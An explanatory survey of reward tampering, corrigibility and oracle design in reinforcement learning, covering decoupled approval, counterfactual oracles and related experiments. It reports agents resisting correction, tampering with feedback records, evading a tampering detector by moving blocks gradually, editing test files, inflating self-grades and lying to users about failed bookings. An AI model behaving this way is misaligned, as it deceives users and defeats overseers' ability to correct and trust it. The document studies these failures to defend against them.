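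$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The user wants the agent to earn its reward through $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ instead, by moving the right stones. Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent of each design would do in this world, and left testing the designs on trained agents to later work.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time $k$, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores those future states with the reward function it has now. The objective changes from

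$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

where $m$ is the last step. Flipping a parameter no longer makes the future look better, because the agent scores the future with the old parameters anyway.

What such an agent does about the user depends on how it predicts its own behavior. After a correction it would start pushing rocks out of the goal area, which is a waste by its present standard. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to prevent the correction:

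$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Here $R_3$ is the reward that the original parameters assign to the third state. The anticipating agent walks around the user, avoids the special squares, and collects the two rocks, for a true value of −2.

Another agent might ignore later changes and plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. It takes the direct route to the rocks, crosses the user's square, and from then on works for the diamond, which gives a true value of 1. In the diagram of its objective, no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward, so it has no reason to influence the parameters, whether to avoid the correction or to seek it. If the user had stood to one side of the route, this agent would have gathered rocks too.

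Some common learning algorithms already ignore similar interference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose supervisor sometimes overrides their actions. Q-learning scores an action on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action next, even if the supervisor would block it. Langlois and Everitt proved that the resulting policy is the one that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies collect the most reward, take the supervisor into account and can learn to evade oversight. Sarsa, which evaluates the policy the agent is currently following, ignores overrides if it scores the next action that the policy chose, but adapts to them if it scores the action taken after any override.

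A drawback of ignoring interference is that a robot won't take care to avoid damage to its own motors, because that damage also changes what its actions do and the robot leaves such changes out of its planning. Everitt and colleagues see the same trade-off for reward functions. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects it from accidents as well as from the user, while an agent that ignores those changes protects it from neither.

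These results rest on assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function has become, because a bonus for keeping the function unchanged would give the agent a reason to resist correction. The results for the ignoring agent need only these two conditions. For the anticipating agent, the reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

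Privacy is hard to maintain in practice. If a company's staff watch the reward model's scores to decide when to step in, the reward model affects the world other than through the agent's actions.

### Learning the intended reward

Both of these agents take the current reward function at face value. A direct learner treats the user's true wishes as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, and then collects the diamond. Feedback $D$ can still affect its reward, but only by way of what the agent does next:

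$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

False feedback would make the agent worse at serving the user's wishes, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This conclusion needs the same three assumptions, applied to the feedback data. Even then, the agent might get its information by unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

The designers also have to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the user's true wishes and so can't learn the relationship from data. If they specify this relationship incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a correction as noise.

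Armstrong and colleagues propose another solution, a third instruction about the envelope. The agent should maximize the reward that people would have written there if they had never switched the agent on. It can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what people would have written. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the designers choose a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts how the user would have set the parameters under that policy, and then gathers diamonds. Its actions can't affect those hypothetical parameters, so there is no path from its actions to the reward function.

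Armstrong and colleagues tested this approach in a gridworld where an agent asks its parents which career to pursue. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. Until it asks, an agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". The ordinary learner learned never to ask and to go straight for the money. It estimated its reward as $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, but its true reward was −0.1. The agent with the fixed policy of going to ask the mother fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

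In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The ordinary learner walked to the mother and back to get the answer it preferred, and scored 9.5. The agent with the fixed policy could already predict her answer, and it went directly to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary learner's detour loses reward whichever career is right.

The comparison favors the fixed policy because the experimenters defined the correct career as the one the mother names. Choosing a good safe policy is the hard part, and a bad choice can make the agent ignore real corrections. Suppose the user sees the agent scratch the floor with a diamond and asks it to stop. If the agent had followed a safe policy of standing next to the user, it would not have scratched the floor, and the user would have had no reason to complain. The agent would therefore predict no complaint under that policy and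 keep scratching.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a combined design in which the agent learns from feedback by one of these two methods but ignores possible changes to the learning method when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the method with a rule that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

### What freezing costs

Developers could avoid this by freezing the reward function before the agent starts. In the gridworld, freezing disables both the special squares and the user's correction, so the agent never stops gathering rocks, for a true value of −2.

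That is worse than the −1 of the standard agent that tampers. With $d$ diamonds and $r$ rocks, the tampering agent collects everything, for a true value of $d - r$, while the frozen reward function yields $-r$. Tampering does better by $d$ because the most an agent can do to this reward function is make it reward everything. A real agent might make its reward function much worse. The frozen pump model, which overrated cheap parts, was only slightly wrong, and its agent still did some good. Freezing therefore relies on the errors already in the model being small.

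An early experiment with learned rewards shows how such errors arise. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers tried gathering all the feedback at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early feedback didn't cover. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

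Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect in small language models. In each of four rounds, a larger reward model, standing in for human raters, compared pairs of new answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons, then trained the language model against it. After a single round, heavy optimization drove the true score below zero. With retraining, the score stayed positive, and it was highest when the researchers kept all the earlier comparisons and restarted the language model from its original version each time. When they instead continued from the previous round's language model, better reward models often couldn't undo the damage, which suggests that a correction can arrive too late even if nobody resists it.

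The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four. This fits a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Let $d$ be a measure of how far training moves the language model from its starting point. Spreading that movement over $k$ rounds of fresh feedback should raise the true score by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

for some constant $\beta$. Going from two rounds to four then brings only as much as going from one to two. Even a repaired reward function may be good only for a certain amount of training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), repaired functions mostly held up when the researchers trained new agents on them for longer, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance deteriorated.

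Wolf and colleagues used a fixed model as the rater, so nothing in the experiment could influence it. Their results therefore show the benefits of updating but not the risks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the risk with a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. If a system always scores itself by Bob's current opinion, it loses 100 points for showing him the first theory and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him raises its total score over three or more steps.

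Freezing Bob's initial opinion removes that plan, but it locks in whatever he believed when the developers asked. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system is rewarded for keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same each time. Basing the reward on the opinions Bob would have had without the system is close to the fixed safe policy. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up on systems meant to change people for the better, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. They compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged some unwanted influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

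### Where approval in advance ranks

In this case, the user rates each of the agent's moves before it happens, and the agent doesn't argue for any of them. If the user can tell which moves help, an approval-directed agent collects the diamond, for a true value of 1. The table compares this with each design.

| Reward-modeling design | What the agent gathers | True value | Lead of approval in advance |
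|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Everything | −1 | 2 |
| Current reward function, anticipates changes | Rocks | −2 | 3 |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | The diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Learns the intended reward directly | The diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Reward function under a fixed safe policy | The diamond | 1 | 0 |
| Reward function frozen at the start | Rocks | −2 | 3 |

As usual, the approval-directed agent looks safer than the standard agent, the anticipating agent and the frozen reward function. But here it no longer looks safer than the other three, which also have no incentive to corrupt the reward function.

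The approval agent could also fall behind the other agents. Agents can push stones but not pull them, so a diamond pushed into a corner stays there. A user rating single pushes has to foresee this, while a user correcting the reward function only has to know that diamonds are better than rocks. In a larger and more crowded grid, the approval agent might well leave the diamond stuck, while the ignoring agent, once corrected, delivers it. But if the ignoring agent's reward function still contains errors, its longer horizon carries the same risk as in Camera Dropbox.

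An approval-directed agent may need a learned model to stand in for the user, in which case developers must also choose whether to freeze that model or keep updating it. Freezing it leaves its errors in place, as with a frozen reward model. A one-step agent has no reason to influence later updates, even if developers keep retraining the model.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) combines early scoring with a goal that people can still correct. The agent receives its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The score is a forecast of how well the action would serve the agent's present goal if the agent could refuse any correction without giving anything up, plus a small bonus for accepting corrections. The AI system makes this forecast itself, whereas in MONA an evaluator does.

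Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent that walks around the user has a mistaken standard by which the direct route is worth 10 if it can refuse the correction and 2 if it can't, while the detour is worth 9. Without a way to refuse, it takes the detour. Under Hudson's scheme with a bonus of 0.1, taking the direct route and accepting the correction scores 10.1, against 9.1 for the detour. The agent therefore walks through the user's square and is corrected to pursue diamonds.

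Hudson tested the scheme in a gridworld where an agent earns reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted an agent that picks fruit as if updates didn't exist but accepts any it receives. Hudson's scheme came closest to this. Giving the agent a large reward for each update did almost as well overall, but that agent often passed up ripe fruit right next to it to go and get an update.

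The scheme discourages the agent from evading the user only if evasion carries some penalty. If the path around the user were as short as the path through them, both would score 10.1 and the agent might take either. Hudson therefore advises developers to design the correction channel so that blocking it always carries at least a small penalty.

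## Decoupled approval: when actions can corrupt the feedback

The user in the rocks-and-diamonds world rated each move before it happened, so no move could affect its own rating. In training, the agent usually acts first and a computer then records the evaluator's rating, so the action may interfere with the record. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that this order gives even a one-step agent trained only on approval a reason to tamper, and they proposed a remedy.

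Suppose the maintenance agent can either work on the pump or press a button on the computer that stores the evaluator's ratings. The evaluator rates working 1 and pressing the button 0, but pressing the button also adds 5 to whatever rating the computer stores at that step. Ordinary approval training uses the stored rating for the action the agent took, which is 1 for working and 5 for pressing the button. The agent therefore learns to press the button, although the evaluator never approved of it.

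In symbols, let $\delta(s,a)$ be the evaluator's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the corruption in the state $s'$ that follows. Ordinary approval training teaches the agent to maximize

$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s, a]$$

The agent could instead describe each action to the evaluator and wait for a rating before doing anything. Nobody has pressed the button yet, so the rating is accurate. But this requires a person to answer before every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait.

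### Taking one action and asking about another

Each training step has four parts:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. Independently, it draws a second action from the same policy as a query. The two are sometimes the same by chance.
3. The evaluator rates the query, and the computer records the rating, along with any corruption that the agent's actual action caused.
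4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the recorded rating. It ignores the action that the agent took.

If the agent tampers with probability $p$, queries about working return $1 + 5p$ on average and queries about tampering return $5p$. The average for working is therefore higher by 1 for every $p$.

A single update can still reinforce tampering if the agent presses the button and happens to ask about pressing it, because the computer then records a 5. But if the agent had asked about working instead, the computer would have recorded a 6, so these errors cancel out on average.

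Uesato and colleagues built this into two standard algorithms. Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to make well-rated actions more likely. In the decoupled version, DA-PG, the update after a query $k$ with recorded rating $\tilde{d}$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The corruption adds $c_{s'} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ to this update. Because the agent draws the query independently of its action, the average of that product is the product of the averages, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is always zero.

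In the pump example, let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the agent tampers rather than works, and let $p$ be the probability that it tampers. Per unit of step size, ordinary approval training changes $\theta$ by $4p(1-p)$ on average, while DA-PG changes it by $-p(1-p)$. For an agent that tampers 10 percent of the time, these changes are $+0.36$ and $-0.09$.

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the approval for each action $k$ in state $s$ and moves it toward each new rating of that action. The decoupled version, DA-QL, needs a correction because changes in the agent's behavior during training can bias these estimates. Suppose the agent tampers 90 percent of the time in the first half of training and 10 percent of the time in the second. It asks about tampering mostly in the first half, when ratings are usually inflated, and about working mostly in the second, when they usually aren't.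 The ratings average 4.1 for tampering and 1.9 for working over the whole of training, even though working's average was 1 point higher than tampering's in each half.

DA-QL therefore divides the step size by the probability of asking the query, so rare queries count for more. In the example, this gives each half of training equal weight, and the averages become 2.5 for tampering and 3.5 for working. Uesato and colleagues tested the correction in a similar two-action world with a corruption of 10, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. DA-QL favored the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of those runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none.

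This failure is also a reason for caution about causal influence diagrams, which start from an assumed objective. DA-QL learns different behavior with and without the correction, even though it receives the same feedback, so Uesato and colleagues analyze the algorithm's updates directly.

### What the guarantee requires

The formal results assume that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query, though the amount may vary from state to state. They also assume that the evaluator rates actions accurately, taking long-term consequences into account. Under these conditions, DA-PG's average update is the same as the one that uncorrupted approval would produce. For DA-QL, the differences between estimates converge to the differences in true approval:

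$$Q(s,k) - Q(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')$$

This second result applies to worlds small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. When DA-PG uses a neural network, it can still settle on a mediocre policy, as any policy-gradient method can.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform one that acts at random. For example, if the computer always stored the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from.

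The guarantee holds even if the evaluator doesn't recognize tampering. In the pump example, the evaluator only has to think that pressing the button is less useful than working.

### Blocks that store the feedback

The main experiments took place in a simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020). The distance between two blocks stores the current feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

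In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. A neural network trained on the task with secure rewards served as the evaluator, and its feedback did not account for tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
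|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

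The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate of accidental collisions. DA-PG matched this rate, but DA-QL did not, perhaps because the correction works less well with neural networks.

Most of the improvement over ordinary RL came without decoupling. The ordinary approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples but didn't go looking for them, as one would expect with a one-step horizon. The horizon may not explain the whole difference, though, because the ordinary RL agent learned from rewards instead of approval. Decoupling then reduced tampering by more than half. For the policy-gradient agents, it changed the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between the two random seeds.

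The detector, a network trained to recognize tampering, penalized the agent and could end the episode. It caught every case of tampering by an ordinary RL agent that it hadn't seen in training. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46 percent of the time.

In another apple-gathering task, the simulated evaluator had learned to avoid tampering. Ordinary approval agents and DA-PG agents both tampered in only 1 percent of episodes, so there was almost no tampering left for decoupling to prevent. Decoupling helped much more in 1,000 small random worlds that satisfied the theorem's condition on corruption, with corruptions larger than the rewards. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80 percent of the evaluator's own return. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 worlds, while ordinary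 approval succeeded in 35 percent.

All of this relied on plentiful, accurate approval. The agents in the 3D world trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### Corruption that decoupling does not cancel

Other kinds of influence break the assumption that every query gains the same amount. The table shows different effects tampering could have in the pump example. In each case, ordinary approval training still records 1 for working and 5 for tampering.

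| Effect of tampering | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering | When working stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every rating at that step | $1 + 5p$ | $5p$ | Always |
| Replaces every rating at that step with 5 | $1 + 4p$ | $5p$ | If $p$ is below 1 |
| Adds 5 only to ratings of tampering at that step | 1 | $5p$ | If $p$ is below 0.2 |
| Permanently convinces the evaluator that tampering deserves a 5 | 1 | 0 before, 5 after | Until the agent first tampers |
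| None, but its description persuades the evaluator to rate it 5 | 1 | 5 | Never |

Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if taking it raises the ratings of queries about that action. In the table, an agent that starts out tampering less than 20 percent of the time will tend to stop, while one that starts above that will tend to tamper more. The threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the size of the corruption, so a corruption of 100 would lower it to 1 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

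A lasting change does harm only if it alters how actions compare. If the button permanently added 5 to every rating, working would still be rated higher than tampering, at 6 versus 5. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that might make its user more generous with high ratings, or give the user simpler preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the generosity raises all ratings equally, decoupling cancels it. But once the user's preferences have changed, every query returns the new preferences. The agent has no incentive to cause this change, but if it does so by accident, training will follow the new preferences.

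Lasting changes matter more for agents that rewrite the software around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the modified code, so tampering can build up from round to round.

### Language models

Decoupling relies on a difference between carrying out an action and describing it. Describing a press of the button doesn't press it, but an evaluator has to read a chatbot's answer to rate it, and reading it can influence them. Asking the evaluator about a second answer that the chatbot never sent wouldn't solve this, because they would have to read that answer too and it could influence them instead.

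The kind of persuasion seen in the shopping adviser example also works on automated judges. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing, and a judge model could give those answers high scores. The remedy was to tell the judge not to give credit for such claims and to make it quote supporting text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), filtering harmful behavior out of the training data stopped a booking assistant from lying to simulated users about failed bookings, but the assistant began steering them away from booking instead.

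Coding agents are closer to the button case, because they can alter the tests that determine their reward. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), agents edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent before the developers began withholding the tests until grading and reversing any edits. These defenses remove the causal path from the action to the record. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than changing the model. Decoupling is more useful where developers can't stop the agent from altering the record.

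Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a different kind of decoupling. They trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. When measured accuracy was the reward instead, the gap between grade and accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.55. The remaining gap may partly reflect the accuracy measure, which compares wording with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

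None of these language-model experiments drew a separate query for the evaluator to rate, although Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen-model version of their loan task as conceptually related to decoupled approval. That version's weakness was persuasion through the query, not corruption of the record.

### Approval against reward modeling

How decoupling changes the ranking depends on whether the agent can also corrupt the reward model's scores. Suppose a frozen reward model gives working and tampering their true values, 1 and 0. If developers compute its scores where the agent can't reach them, the agent under reward modeling works. The ordinary approval-directed agent tampers and does worse by 1, and decoupling its approval makes the two equal. If the button also adds 5 to the reward model's scores, the agent under reward modeling and the ordinary approval-directed agent both tamper,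 and the agent with decoupled approval does better than either by 1.

Decoupling doesn't help when the evaluator finds the description of tampering persuasive, and approval stays 1 below a reward model that the agent can't reach.

Decoupling also commits developers to foresight feedback, because the evaluator has no real outcome to look at unless the queried action happens to match the one taken. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes approval harder to give, since the evaluator has to imagine what would have followed. In the shop, a customer rating a recommendation the adviser never made would have no purchase to check it against, and would again have to rely on the adviser's description of the television.

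## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Decoupled approval protects the feedback by asking the evaluator about an action other than the one the agent took. Developers can protect the feedback for a question-answering system, or oracle, more simply. The oracle's only action is its answer, so they can keep it from affecting the outcome by hiding the answer whenever they intend to score it.

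### Predictions that come true because people believe them

Suppose traders ask an oracle what a company's share price will be in a week, and a program later rewards the oracle for accuracy. The traders act on the answer, so the answer can move the price. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that this may make a good prediction wrong. It may also make a bad prediction right, as with the bankruptcy forecast in Everitt and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks.

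The oracle can even score better by causing the bankruptcy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price would otherwise be around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and that the oracle's penalty is the square of its error. If it predicts 50, its average penalty is 25, the variance of the price. If it predicts zero and the prediction ruins the company, its penalty is zero. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, mentions a preference for more predictable worlds as one hidden goal that an oracle could develop in this way.

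Ordinary forecasts also change what they forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which affect what consumers do, and crime forecasts, which affect where the police go. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system made the same prediction every time. When the system always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose only because people changed their choices, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

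Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10 percent would become true once announced, and so would an answer of 90 percent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive system would in effect choose among such answers.

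### A reward paid only on erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. They deliberately assume the worst about the oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the maximum reward. Each question then goes through three steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. Hiding the answer is called an erasure and happens only rarely.
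2. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle earns no reward for persuading readers to release it, because people read only the answers whose reward is already fixed at zero.

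The automated system uses a proper scoring rule. Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a share price, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. A scoring rule $S(F, o)$ is proper if the expected score is highest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Minus the squared error is one such rule. If $F$ has the expected value $\mu$ and the answer doesn't affect it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2\right] = -(\mu - o)^2 - \text{Var}(F)$$

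The oracle can't change the variance, so its best answer is $\mu$. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for other proper scoring rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex function $g$ and set

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\, g'(o)$$

The expected score is the height at $\mu$ of the tangent line to $g$ at $o$. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the score can't exceed $g(\mu)$, and it equals $g(\mu)$ only when $o = \mu$.

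Now let $E$ stand for erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is $I_E\, S(F,o)$, and its expected reward is

$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(F,o) \mid E\right] + (1 - P(E)) \times 0$$

The answer has no effect on the random draw, so the oracle does best by maximizing the expected score given erasure. When an erasure happens, nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect $F$ and $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. Because the scoring rule is proper, the best answer is

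$$o^* = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

This is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but does not change the best answer.

The derivation fails for an ordinary predictor, whose answers are always read and scored, because the answer can change $F$. The predictor may then score best with an answer that is neither honest nor self-fulfilling. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of failing if the forecast is 0, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to that chance. A forecast of 40 percent would come true, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.20, although the company then has a 20 percent chance of failing. The falsely reassuring forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with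 proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best-scoring answer isn't self-fulfilling, even if exactly one self-fulfilling answer exists.

A counterfactual oracle can also name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. The system scores that probability with $S_g$, based on whether the named outcome happened. If the oracle honestly reports a probability $o$, its expected score is $g(o)$, so when $g$ is increasing, the oracle maximizes its expected score by naming the most likely outcome.

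Developers can only ask questions whose answers the automated system can check after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Otherwise, the oracle has no incentive to give a useful answer when people do read it.

### An actual and a hypothetical world

Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer, and it affects what happens. In the hypothetical copy, nobody reads it. The reward compares the answer with the hypothetical outcome:

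$$\text{answer} \to \text{actual state} \qquad\qquad \text{answer} \to \text{reward} \leftarrow \text{hypothetical state}$$

No path leads from the answer through either state to the reward, so the diagram rules out a control incentive on both.

*Understanding Agent Incentives* gives a separate diagram for each result of the random draw. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into the reward. When the answer stays hidden, no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world. The oracle can therefore influence the world only when doing so cannot change its reward.

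The erasures could also happen only in the oracle's planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that chooses its answer as if people will see a blank screen, while its real users read every answer. Nobody has to go without an answer, but the oracle must learn how people behave in front of a blank screen from records that contain no such cases. The paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them as little as a blank screen.

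Real erasures provide the missing data. They are also chosen at random after the oracle has answered, so, as the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains, the oracle can't prepare one kind of answer for scoring and another for readers. If it behaves well on hidden answers, it should behave equally well on the ones people read. But the post also warns that training might produce a system that optimizes something other than its score on the current question, and a good scoring rule doesn't prevent that.

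### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company $i$ earns $u = 26 - i$, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns

$$0.7\,u + 0.6\,o$$

Company 20 would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, so the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. When the public reads this prediction, the company earns $4.2 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. A self-fulfilling prediction $o$ must satisfy $o = 4.2 + 0.6\,o$, which gives 10.5.

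Once the oracle has learned the unread profits, its published prediction for every company is too low by

$$0.7u + 0.6u - u = 0.3u$$

The squares of the numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5, so the mean squared error of the published predictions is $0.09 \times 212.5$, or about 19.1. This fits Armstrong and O'Rourke's plot of the two errors during training, where the error on hidden answers goes to zero but the error on published ones does not. More training wouldn't help, since the oracle gets no feedback on published answers and already gives the best answer to the question it faces.

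Training on hidden answers still makes the published ones more accurate. A network that predicted 0 for every company would have a mean squared error of 212.5 when nobody read its predictions and about 104 when people did. Learning to predict profits in the unread cases lowers the error on published predictions to 19.1.

An ordinary predictor can converge to 10.5 without planning. Suppose developers publish a forecast of 6, retrain the predictor on the resulting profit of 7.8, publish that as the next forecast, and repeat. The forecasts go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and each round closes 40 percent of the remaining gap to 10.5. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that two kinds of repeated training lead to self-fulfilling predictions and warns that this could have bad consequences.

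In this experiment, self-fulfilling forecasts raise every profit by 75 percent, but that benefit depends on the formula for how the public reacts. *Predicting perverse donors* argues that people expect outcomes with and without a prediction to be similar only because they assume predictions hardly change behavior. A sufficiently unusual prediction might lead people to do things they would never have thought of otherwise.

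### The same oracle under two timings

Suppose first that the companies' profits are on record before any forecast appears. An ordinary predictor and a counterfactual oracle then have the same best answer, and neither has an incentive to steer the outcome. The ordinary predictor is the better choice because it learns from every case. If 5 percent of answers are erased, the counterfactual oracle gets feedback only on those cases, one-twentieth as much as the ordinary predictor, and its users get no answer in them.

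Both the profits and the record of them must be settled before anyone reads the forecast. If a clerk reads the forecast before entering the profit, the ordinary predictor can gain by influencing the clerk. Developers also can't assume that a predictor trained only on settled outcomes will be safe once its answers can affect outcomes. The essay *underspecification of oracle ai* points out that such training data contain no examples of a prediction affecting its outcome, so it is unclear how the predictor will generalize. The same doubt applies to the counterfactual oracle's training data.

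If people read the forecast before the profits are settled, the counterfactual oracle is safer, because the ordinary predictor has an incentive to steer the outcome. But the ordinary predictor's forecast of 10.5 for company 20 is correct, while the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 is wrong by 1.8. Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Anyone who has read the answer isn't in a world where nobody reads it. An analyst who knew how the public reacts could correct the 6 to 7.8, but if the public then acted on the corrected figure, the company would earn 8.88.

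*Counterfactual Planning* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. Suppose a pump will certainly fail on Friday unless the staff repair it, and they will repair it if an oracle puts the chance of failure at 50 percent or more. No forecast can come true, because any figure of 50 percent or more prevents the failure and any lower figure lets it happen. An ordinary predictor scored by squared error does best by giving exactly 50 percent. The counterfactual oracle gives 100 percent, an accurate warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

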